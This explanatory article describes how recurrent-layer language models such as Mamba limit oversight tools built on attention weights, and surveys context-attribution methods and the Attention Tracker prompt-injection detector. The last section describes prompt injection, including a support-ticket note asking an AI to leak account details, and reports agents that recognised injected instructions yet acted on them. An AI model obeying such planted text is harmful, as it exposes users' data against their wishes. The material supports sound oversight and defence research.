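# What oversight loses when language models have no attention patterns to inspect

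## How attention layers and recurrent layers carry information between tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. To predict well, the network has to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and most language models do this with *attention*. For each token, attention computes a share for that token and every earlier one, then mixes information from them in those proportions. People can read these shares, and researchers use them in many of their tools for finding out where a model got a claim or whether it obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page.

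Many newer models carry most information between tokens with *recurrent layers*, which keep a fixed-size block of numbers and update it at every token. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is the best-known family of these models. A recurrent layer never computes how much one token draws on another, so a tool that reads those attention weights has nothing to read. How much information an overseer (a person or program that checks what a model did and why) loses depends on how both kinds of layer work.

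### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter models that Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained at NVIDIA for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token's position and adds the result back in. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and the model makes its prediction from the final version.

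A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector without using any other position's. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer does the same, with a small router that picks a few of many MLPs for each token. So if the residual stream at "she" contains information about an "Anna" mentioned earlier, an attention layer or a recurrent layer must have moved it there.

### One attention pattern, worked out

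An attention layer consists of several *heads* that run side by side, each with its own learned weights. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including that one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the whole operation as

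$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)\,V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens. (A language model also blocks every token from the tokens after it, and working models usually scale the comparisons down before the softmax. The example below leaves the scaling out.)

For example, an attention head might have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) for the tokens "Anna", "slept" and "she". If the query at "she" is (2, 0), multiplying it entry by entry with each key and adding the results gives the scores 2, 0 and 1. The softmax raises e, about 2.718, to each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the query at "slept" is (1, 0), the same steps give 0.73 for "Anna" and 0.27 for "slept" itself. "Anna" has no token before it, so its full weight goes to itself.

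| Token doing the reading | "Anna" | "slept" | "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 1.00 | | |
| "slept" | 0.73 | 0.27 | |
| "she" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Each number in the table is an *attention weight*, and the full table is the head's *attention pattern* for this text. If the values are single numbers (10 for "Anna", 20 for "slept" and 5 for "she"), the head's output at "she" is 0.67 × 10 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.24 × 5, or about 9.7. The head adds a transformed version of this output to the residual stream.

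Attention weights give an overseer a lot to inspect. Every head has a weight for every pair of tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Transformer (an all-attention model) of Waleffe and colleagues has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention patterns for one text. If the text is 1,000 tokens long, each pattern has about half a million weights. Fast attention software usually discards the weights as it runs, so someone has to request them, but they are well defined, and recomputing them takes little compute for a text of moderate length.

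Some heads also have recognisable functions. An *induction head* attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists several other kinds that earlier researchers found, including heads that select the answer letter in multiple-choice prompts and heads that retrieve facts from far back in a long text. Once researchers know a head's function, they can interpret its pattern on a new text much more easily.

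An attention weight shows how much a head drew from a position, but not what the rest of the model did with the result. By the twentieth layer, the residual stream at "Anna" also holds information that earlier layers moved there from other tokens, so a large weight on that position does not necessarily mean that the head drew mostly on the name.

Attention layers leave a second thing to inspect. When a model generates text, its software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so as not to recompute them at each step. This store is the *KV cache*, and it has a separate entry for every token in every attention layer. An overseer can delete the entries for one sentence and see whether the output changes, or cut the cache off after token 500 and have exactly what the attention layers held at that moment. (Deleting an entry does not undo its influence on later entries, which may already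 contain traces of it.)

### The recurrent update

A recurrent layer replaces the growing cache with a *recurrent state* of fixed size. In a *state-space model* (SSM), the family to which Mamba belongs, the update and the readout are

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t$$

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t is the state after that token, and y_t is the output. A_t sets how much of the old state carries over, B_t sets how the new input enters the state, and C_t sets how the layer produces the output from the state.

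For comparison, take the same three tokens, with inputs 10, 20 and 5. Let the state be a single number that starts at zero, and let C be 1 throughout. B is 1 for "Anna", 0.1 for "slept" and 0.4 for "she", while A is 0.9 at "slept" and 0.8 at "she". After "Anna" the state is 10. After "slept" it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. After "she" it is 0.8 × 11 + 0.4 × 5 = 10.8, and the output is the same because C is 1.

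The layer's whole memory of the text is now the number 10.8. The part that came from "Anna" can't be identified from that number alone, and many other inputs would have produced the same one. Because the update is linear, someone who kept every A, B and C could later calculate that "Anna" accounts for 7.2 of the 10.8, but the layer doesn't compute that figure when producing its output.

Actual states are far bigger than one number. In the model described in NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each Mamba layer has 128 heads, each with a state of 64 by 128 numbers. That makes about a million numbers per layer, regardless of how many tokens the model has read.

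A recurrent state also cannot return to an earlier position. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a KV cache, which software can cut at any earlier token. An overseer who wants the state as it stood at token 500 needs a copy saved at that point, or has to run the text through again. Rerunning recovers the state because the inputs fully determine it, but it takes extra computation.

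### What "selective" means, and how the versions differ

Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every position, so a comma and a person's name entered the state by the same rule and faded at the same rate. Mamba computes B_t, C_t and a *step size* Δ_t from the current token, and the step size sets the decay A_t. The layer is called *selective* because it can write one token strongly into the state and barely record another. Dao and Gu report that selective models perform much better than earlier ones on information-dense data such as language.

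Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mamba-3* that a larger step size makes the layer forget faster and weight the current token more heavily, while a smaller one preserves the state and adds little. In their notation, the decay is e^(ΔA), where Δ is the step size and A is negative. With A at −1, a step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and writes the new input at a strength of 0.1, while a step of 2 keeps 14% and writes at a strength of 2.

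A recurrent layer therefore selects information largely when a token arrives. It has to set how strongly the state stores a name before any question about that name appears, and C_t can later read only what remains. An attention head instead selects when it reads, with every earlier key and value still in the cache.

Three successors to the original Mamba layer matter for current models and research:

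- *Mamba-2* uses one decay number per head where Mamba had a separate one for each state entry, a slight loss of flexibility that lets the hardware work in large matrix multiplications and makes the core computation 2 to 8 times faster, according to Dao and Gu.
- *Mamba-3* also brings the previous token's input into each update, lets state entries rotate as well as shrink (through complex numbers), and has a variant with several reads and writes per step.
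- *Gated DeltaNet* first removes some or all of what the state holds under the current key and then writes the new value, so that it can overwrite an old entry where Mamba-2 only lets it fade.

The rotation in Mamba-3 helps the model keep a running result up to date from token to token. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 almost perfectly solved synthetic arithmetic tasks that require this, while Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing.

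For Gated DeltaNet, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba, give an update that amounts to two steps, a decay and then a correction:

$$\bar S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \bar S_t + \beta_t\, k_t\,\bigl(v_t - \bar S_t^\top k_t\bigr)^\top$$

The state S is a matrix that links keys to values, α is the decay and β is the strength of the correction. The large bracket is the difference between the new value and the value the decayed state stores under that key. Suppose the state stores the value 10 under some key of length one, and the same key arrives with the value 4. With β at 1, Gated DeltaNet replaces the 10 with 4. Mamba-2 with a decay of 0.9 and a full-strength write would store 0.9 × 10 + 4 = 13.

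Mamba and Mamba-2 layers contain one more route between tokens, a short convolution that mixes each position with its nearest predecessors before the state update. The window is four tokens wide in the Mamba-2 models of Waleffe and colleagues. Information can move between neighbouring tokens through this convolution without passing through the recurrent state, so anyone tracing it has to check both routes. Mamba-3 can work without the convolution.

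The term "linear attention" can mislead newcomers. Many papers use it for Gated DeltaNet, and sometimes for Mamba, because the update can be rewritten to resemble attention without the softmax. These layers have quantities named queries and keys, but they carry the past in a fixed-size state and produce no attention pattern when run.

### Why developers use recurrent layers

The computation attention needs in training grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. During generation, the KV cache grows with every token. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work and needs the same amount of memory for each new token, however long the text. Dao and Gu compared their Mamba-2 algorithm with FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of attention. The two were equally fast at about 2,000 tokens, and Mamba-2 was six times faster at 16,000.

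Liu and colleagues give memory figures for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba that has both attention and recurrent layers. Its recurrent state takes about 49 MiB whatever the prompt length, while its KV cache takes about 32 KiB per token. The cache becomes larger than the state at around 1,500 tokens and reaches about 3 GiB at 100,000 tokens.

The saving comes with weaker recall, because a fixed-size state cannot keep everything. Waleffe and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1.1 trillion tokens and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with five worked examples in the prompt. The Transformer scored 46% and Mamba-2 scored 29%. Training on 3.5 trillion tokens narrowed the gap to just over one percentage point, but the pure state-space models still struggled to look up a number in a long phone book.

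Adding a few attention layers fixed most of this. The same team built a *hybrid model* with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 MLP layers. It beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted it would generate text up to eight times faster than the Transformer.

### Which released models use them

Hybrids are now common among the strongest open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Tan and colleagues compared eleven that scored highly as of September 22, 2026. Five contain recurrent layers: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. All eleven keep some form of attention over stored tokens, so none is purely recurrent.

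Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (February 2026), Qwen3.6 (April) and Qwen3.8 (August) all have three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Kimi K3 has the same ratio but uses KDA, a relative of Gated DeltaNet that gives each channel of the state its own decay. IBM's Granite 4.0-H has a smaller share of attention layers. Zeng and colleagues count four in forty in the two versions they studied, and the rest are Mamba-2.

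NVIDIA's newest hybrids, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning, date from October 2026. NVIDIA built the 120-billion-parameter Super from Nemotron 3 Super and the 30-billion-parameter Lightning from Nemotron 3 Nano (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026), so their layer counts should match those of their parents. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) breaks down the 52 layers of Nano, and Glenn Lockwood's reference page *Nemotron 3* does the same for the 88 layers of Super. The 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has the same kind of architecture.

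| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Granite 4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | *Nemotron 3* |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA | 11 | Tan and colleagues |

The rows of the table are not quite comparable. NVIDIA counts each MoE block as a separate layer, and the table omits these layers (23 in Nano and 40 in Super), while a layer in Qwen3.5 includes its MLP. The attention layers in GLM-5.3-Flash and one of the Qwen3.8 models are *sparse*, meaning that each token draws on only a selected subset of the earlier tokens, so even these layers have no attention weight for many pairs of tokens.

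Each query head produces one attention pattern that an overseer can inspect. Nemotron 3 Super has 32 query heads in each of its 8 attention layers, so it has 256 patterns. If all 48 layers that move information between tokens were attention layers of that kind, it would have 1,536.

Pure state-space language models have stayed much smaller than the largest hybrids. Waleffe and colleagues noted in 2024 that controlled comparisons with Transformers had until then used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Their own models had 8 billion, and the main results for Mamba-3 come from models with 1.5 billion. The hybrid Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Experiments on Mamba without attention therefore usually use models hundreds of times smaller than the largest hybrids, and their results may not hold at that scale.

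### Three tests that need no attention pattern

Researchers have other ways to study a model's insides, and these work on any layer whose internal values they can read or change.

*Ablation* means removing an input or component, or setting a component's output to zero, to see how the model's output changes. If nothing changes, the component may still have mattered, since other parts can make up for the loss.

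*Activation patching* means copying an internal value from one run of the model into another to test whether that value causes a behaviour. The two runs usually differ in one detail, so a changed answer suggests that the copied value carried information about that detail.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the language of the text or the truth of a statement, from a model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

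Zeng and colleagues ran the first two tests on the same recurrent layers and got results that look contradictory. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary of word pairs and asked for the entry under one word. When they zeroed the output of one block of three recurrent layers, the model still answered every question correctly because later layers compensated. This test alone would have suggested that the block hardly mattered. But when they replaced the block's output at the last token with its output from a prompt that asked about a different word, the model gave the other word's entry in 99% of cases.

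## Which source did a claim come from?

Zeng and colleagues applied ablation to layers, and it also works on documents. Suppose a model answers a question from 50 retrieved documents and one claim in the answer looks wrong. A reviewer can delete a document from the prompt and see whether the claim becomes less likely. If the model has attention layers, the reviewer can also look up which documents the answer's tokens drew on, which takes far less computation.

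*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. One of the model's sources was a joke comment on Reddit. Anyone who wants to fix such an error has to find the source first.

Researchers call this task *context attribution*, which means scoring how much each part of the input contributed to a given piece of output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the passage that caused a claim from a passage that supports it. If a model misreads a date, the misread passage caused the claim but does not support it. Most of the methods below are designed to find the cause, so the reviewer still has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

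### Reading the source from attention weights

The simplest method is to average the attention weights. The reviewer runs the model once over the documents, the question and the finished answer, and records the attention weight from each answer token to each document token. Averaging these weights over all heads, layers and answer tokens gives one number per document token, and averaging those numbers over a passage gives the passage's score.

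Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* how a plain average of attention weights across heads can go wrong. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, for a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two heads in other layers put high weights on seemingly unrelated text. The plain average counts all three heads equally.

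Their own method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of source i is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where a is the attention that the answer gives to source s_i in head h of layer ℓ, and θ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took 2,000 examples and blocked a random half or so of the sources in each, 32 times over. They recorded how the probability of the answer changed and fitted the coefficients to predict those changes. This training takes about 64,000 *forward passes* (a forward pass is one run of the model over a text). Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass, and the scores are about as accurate as those from methods that remove sources afresh for every answer.

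*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of the plain average. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops, and the weights on the rest are noisy. Suppose a relevant passage of 100 tokens has five tokens with a weight of 0.02 and 95 with a weight of 0.0002. Its average is about 0.0012, so an irrelevant passage with a weight of 0.0015 on every token would outrank it. AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage, so the relevant passage scores 0.02 and the irrelevant one 0.0015.

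The other weakness appears when several passages could each have led to the answer. A token's attention weights sum to one, so similar passages have to share them. If one document token has an exponentiated score of 8 and all other tokens' exponentiated scores add up to 2, that token gets 80% of the weight. With a second token like it, each gets 44%, and with five, each gets 19%. AttnTrace therefore runs the model on random subsets of the passages and averages the scores. By default it uses 30 subsets, each with 40% of the passages, so that fewer similar passages share the weight in each run.

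The AttnTrace paper tests its method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. For each question, the model read 50 documents, including five false ones planted to push the same wrong answer. Each tracing method then had to name five documents as sources of the answer. AttnTrace's precision (the share of named documents that were planted) and recall (the share of planted documents that it named) were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, the best earlier method. AttnTrace took 8.1 seconds per answer, and TracLLM took 135.3.

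Experimenters who plant documents know which ones led to the model's answer, which they wouldn't know for an ordinary claim. The test is also unusual, because five documents written to push one answer are easier to tell apart from the rest than a single passage that a model has slightly misread.

### Removing sources and scoring the answer again

Other methods need only the probability that the model assigns to its answer, which any language model provides. *Leave-one-out* deletes one source at a time and measures how far that probability falls:

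$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Here R is the answer, Q the question, C all the sources and s_i the source that the reviewer deletes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, note that this takes one pass per source plus one for the full text. Fifty documents therefore take 51 passes. The method quickly becomes impractical when each sentence is treated as a source, because the Wikipedia articles in one of the ContextCite datasets average 166 sentences and have up to 872.

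ContextCite gets by with fewer passes because it removes many sources at once. It works in four steps:

1. Keep or drop each source at random, with even odds.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sources were present. The coefficient of each source is its score.

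The regression pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that a claim usually depends on only a few sources, so 32 runs can be enough for many more than 32 sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences this way and found two that mattered. Across three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and average attention at predicting the effect of removing sources.

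To find five texts among 200, TracLLM divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the best five and splits each in half. It repeats this until each group holds one text, which takes five or six rounds. It can score a group using leave-one-out or *Shapley values*, which average the effect of adding a text over many combinations of the other texts. Each Shapley score takes many passes, so TracLLM is slow even though it scores only about 60 groups.

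Three other methods also need no attention weights and take less compute. A reviewer can give the model each source alone and see which makes the answer likely. The reviewer can also use one forward pass and one backward pass to calculate the *gradient*, which measures how the answer's probability responds to a tiny change in each input token. Or the reviewer can ask the model to cite its sources, although an attacker can insert text that instructs it to cite the wrong ones.

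### When two documents state the same fact

Leave-one-out fails when two sources support the same claim. For example, it fails if documents A and B both say that a bridge opened in 1932, document C is about something else, and the model answers "1932".

| Documents about the bridge in the prompt | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

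If the reviewer deletes A, the model still has B and the probability stays at 0.9, so A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason, and so does C. Leave-one-out therefore doesn't identify any source for the answer.

Random subsets give a different result. When A is present, the probability is always 0.9. When A is absent, B is present half the time, so the average is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The difference of 0.4 is A's coefficient in the regression. B gets 0.4 as well, and C gets zero because the average is 0.7 with or without it. (ContextCite's log-odds scale changes these numbers but not the pattern.)

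This remedy becomes less effective as the number of copies grows. With m copies of the fact, one copy matters only when all the others are absent, so its coefficient is 0.8 / 2^(m−1). With five copies, each gets a coefficient of 0.05. Out of 32 random subsets, only one on average lacks all five copies, and if none does, the regression cannot detect the copies' effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model may fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest holding back a few random subsets to check its predictions.

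The HotpotQA test for AttnTrace had this problem, with five planted documents, each enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. Leave-one-out had a precision of only 0.27 on this test. This result is weak evidence of how it would do on a claim with one source.

Giving the model each source alone handles duplicates well, since A and B each raise the probability to 0.9. It fails when the answer needs two sources together. Wang, Zou and colleagues give the example of one text saying that Alice is taller than Bob and another saying that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" likely, but removing either one would undermine the answer, so leave-one-out works here. Running both tests covers both cases and takes roughly as much compute as leave-one-out alone.

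### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights were controversial well before these tools existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace (2019) studied models with an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same output. They argued that attention weights do not explain a prediction if they can change this much with little effect on it.

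Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so swapping in other weights by hand shows little about the weights the model uses. As a fairer test, they trained new models to make the same predictions with different attention. The new models' attention weights were less useful than the original ones as a guide for a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

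Part of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Work on context attribution has mostly settled on the narrower question of whether attention weights predict how a model's output changes when a source is removed. The answer depends on the model. In the ContextCite experiments, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, and a reviewer could not have told the two cases apart by looking at the weights. AT2 made attention predictive on the related Phi-3.5-mini, but only after its developers had used thousands of removals to learn which attention heads to rely on.

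Attention weights are therefore a shortcut to a result that removing sources gives directly, and reviewers can still remove sources when a model has no attention weights. How much extra compute this takes depends on the number of answers. Training AT2 takes 64,000 passes, as many as removing sources for 2,000 answers at 32 passes each. A reviewer with one suspicious claim would do better to remove sources anyway, but a company that wants sources for millions of answers would need more than 60 times as much compute per answer without AT2.

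AttnTrace's lead on HotpotQA suggests that tracing claims without attention patterns may lose some accuracy as well as speed. The lead was much smaller when the AttnTrace team planted instructions instead of false documents in long contexts from the MuSiQue dataset. In that test, AttnTrace reached a precision of 0.99 in 22 seconds, while giving the model each text alone reached 0.94 in 4 seconds.

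### Which methods run on a state-space model

The table compares the methods on the HotpotQA test, with 50 documents and Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer. The precision and times come from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Runs unchanged on a state-space model | Passes per answer | Precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | No | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | No | Less than 1, after about 64,000 for training | 0.66 | 1.5 |
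| AttnTrace | No | 30, each over 40% of the documents | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Each source alone | Yes | 50 short ones | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | 51 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | Yes | 32 or more | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | Yes | Depends on how it scores groups | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Gradient | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Asking for citations | Yes | 1 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

The time reported for ContextCite seems too long for 32 passes, since 51 passes of leave-one-out took 27 seconds. The AttnTrace paper probably ran ContextCite with several hundred random subsets, so it would usually take much less time than the table suggests, and its precision might also be lower.

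The method runs unchanged on models without attention, but that doesn't show it works as well on them. The ContextCite experiments used Llama-3 and Phi-3-mini, and the AttriBoT experiments used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all of them Transformers. Recurrent models might give different results because their state has limited room, so deleting a long irrelevant document may help the model retain the others. That document would then get a negative score, and the scores of the others would depend on whether it was present, which a linear regression can't capture.

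*PICASO* (Liu, Achille and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It used a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters to pick the passage most relevant to a given answer in MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries with candidate passages and answers. Giving the model each passage on its own identified the right one 69.9% of the time, and ordinary leave-one-out did so 69.0% of the time, so both methods give usable scores on a state-space model. But the answers came from the dataset, so the test does not show whether either method can find the source of a claim the model itself made.

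The same team found a way to make leave-one-out much cheaper, which relies on the linear update of the state. For one layer, the state after reading passage 1 and then passage 2 is

$$x(u_1 u_2) = A(u_2)\, x(u_1) + x(u_2)$$

where x(u) is the state that a passage leaves when the layer starts from zero, and A(u) is the total decay over that passage. Say passage 1 leaves 10, passage 2 leaves 4, and passage 2 halves whatever was there before. Reading both gives 0.5 × 10 + 4 = 9. Without passage 1 the state is 4, and without passage 2 it is 10. A reviewer who has stored both states and the decay can calculate all three without running the model over the passages again.

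For 50 passages of 200 tokens each, plus a question and answer totaling 100 tokens, ordinary leave-one-out processes about 505,000 tokens. With stored states, the model reads each passage once and the question and answer 51 times, which comes to about 15,000 tokens. An attention layer has no equally simple rule for merging passages that it read separately.

The formula is exact for a single layer but only approximate for a whole model, because the inputs to later layers depend on what earlier layers read. Liu and colleagues measured the gap on MS MARCO. The model's average loss on the answers (lower is better) was 2.42 without any passages, 1.42 when it read them in the usual way, and 1.52 with combined states. Leave-one-out still did better with combined states, at 73.2%. The team attributes this to averaging over several orders of the passages, which removes the influence of an arbitrary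 order. A reviewer asking why a model gave a particular answer should be more careful, because the model read the passages in one specific order before answering.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel point out that a Transformer running ordinary leave-one-out can reuse the KV cache for everything before the deleted source, which saves about half the computation. A state-space model can also avoid reprocessing that text if the software stores a copy of the state at the start of each source.

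Researchers have proposed methods that look inside Mamba as well. *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the layers to the input tokens. *X-VMamba* (2025), a paper on vision models, suggests scoring retrieved passages by how strongly they influence the state, but this is still only a proposal for language models.

### Context or stored knowledge

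A model may also have learned a fact in training. If it would answer "1932" with a probability of 0.88 without any documents, deleting the document that contains that answer barely changes that probability, so the document gets a score near zero even though it supports the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (July 2026) tested how serious this is in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts not used in that training. They adapted four attribution methods (ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley) to label each passage as known from training or new. The best result was 52% of labels correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

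The extra training also changed which passages ranked highest. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings before and after the training, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and found scores between 0.34 and 0.56.

The 52% result is less damning than it looks. None of the four methods was designed to label passages, so the team had to write rules that turned scores into labels. They also kept only questions that a model could answer without any passages after the extra training, so removing any passage, new or not, should matter little. The change in rankings is stronger evidence, because it shows that a score depends on what a model already knows as well as on the documents.

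All four methods use only the model's probabilities or internal vectors, so the result doesn't show whether attention weights would do better. Attention weights might show that a head attended to the passage, but not whether the answer depended on it.

A reviewer can partly check where a claim came from by running the model with and without the documents. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares the model's predictions for each answer token in the two runs. If the prediction for "1932" hardly changes, the model did not need the documents for it. The reviewer can then change the date in the documents to 1947 and ask again. If the model now answers "1947", it follows the documents when they conflict with what it learned in training. Both checks work on a state-space model.

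A claim that builds on an earlier one may seem to have no source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, which stays in place while the reviewer removes documents. The reviewer can find the source of the age by tracing the year of birth instead.

### A Transformer as a stand-in

A reviewer can use attention weights from a separate Transformer to trace a state-space model's answer. The reviewer gives the Transformer the same documents and the answer, then runs AttnTrace on the Transformer.

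Using one model's attention weights to trace another model's answers works well for planted instructions. AttnTrace used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers by GPT-5, whose attention weights OpenAI does not release. The method found 92% of the text segments that contained planted instructions, compared with 93% for Llama's own answers. Deleting the five segments it ranked highest cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. The attention weights show only what Llama drew on, so the evidence that GPT-5 relied on those segments comes from deleting them.

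However, a planted instruction is conspicuous to almost any model, and an ordinary mistake may not be. If a state-space model confuses two people with similar names, there is no reason to expect a Transformer that keeps them apart to attend to the passage that caused the confusion.

The stand-in may also have different knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated strongly with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, but all of these models were Llama models with similar architecture and training. Trinh and colleagues found that a little extra training was enough to reorder the passages within the same model. A Transformer and a state-space model from different developers differ far more than one model does before and after such training.

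The two models also differ in memory. The stand-in keeps every document in its KV cache, so it could attribute a claim to a passage that the state-space model no longer retained when it wrote the claim. The claim may instead have been a guess.

A stand-in is safer when it is used to shorten the list of sources. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used a small model to discard half of the sources and found that the other half contained 90% of the important ones. The reviewer can then delete the remaining sources, one by one or in random groups, from the prompt of the model that made the claim. With 50 documents, this halves the number of passes but misses about one important source in ten.

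## Was an injected instruction obeyed?

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants an instruction in a web page, message or file that a model reads. AttnTrace finds the instruction after the model has written its answer. That can be too late if the model is an *agent*, which calls tools and acts for a user, because it may already have sent an email or moved money.

Suppose an agent summarises support tickets, and one ticket includes a note to AI systems asking for confidential account details. The operator may want to know three different things:

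- *Presence*: whether the ticket contains an instruction aimed at the model.
- *Recognition*: whether the model registers the note as suspicious, in its written reasoning or its internal values.
- *Obedience*: whether the model does what the note asks.

The answers often differ. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B, a Transformer, had just read an injected instruction and a probe had detected it. GPT-5.4 then judged the model's reasoning and next action. In 31% of the turns the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In 47% it did, but the action still failed to resist the injection. The model recognised the risk and also acted safely in only 22%. (The turns came from two especially hard settings, so the shares would probably look better in ordinary use.)

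Many injections also have no effect. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, gave Qwen3-8B 500 sentiment-classification prompts that contained injected instructions. With the plainest task instruction, 322 of the attacks failed. With each of the two most carefully worded task instructions, all 500 failed, so a filter that blocked every injection would have stopped 500 tasks the model could have done correctly.

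An operator can usually tell afterwards whether a model obeyed an injected instruction by looking at what it wrote or did. Detectors that read internal values are attractive mainly because they can detect this before the model starts responding.

### How Attention Tracker works

The best-known detector of this kind, *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), reads attention weights at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the start of its response from the residual stream there. In ordinary prompts, certain heads at this position put much of their weight on the user's instruction. When the data contains an injected instruction, those heads shift weight from the user's instruction to the injected one, which the team calls the *distraction effect*.

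Only some heads show it, so the method first has to find them:

1. GPT-4 writes 30 ordinary sentences, and the researchers make a second copy of each with a simple injected instruction at the end.
2. The model reads all 60 texts, each together with a harmless task instruction.
3. For every head, the software adds up the attention weights from the last token to the task instruction.
4. The method keeps a head if its weights on the two sets of texts are far enough apart.

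The condition in the last step is

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\,\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Say a head gives the task instruction an average weight of 0.60 in normal texts and 0.20 in attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The two sides are 0.48 and 0.36, so the method keeps the head. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the sides would be 0.36 and 0.44, and the method would drop it.

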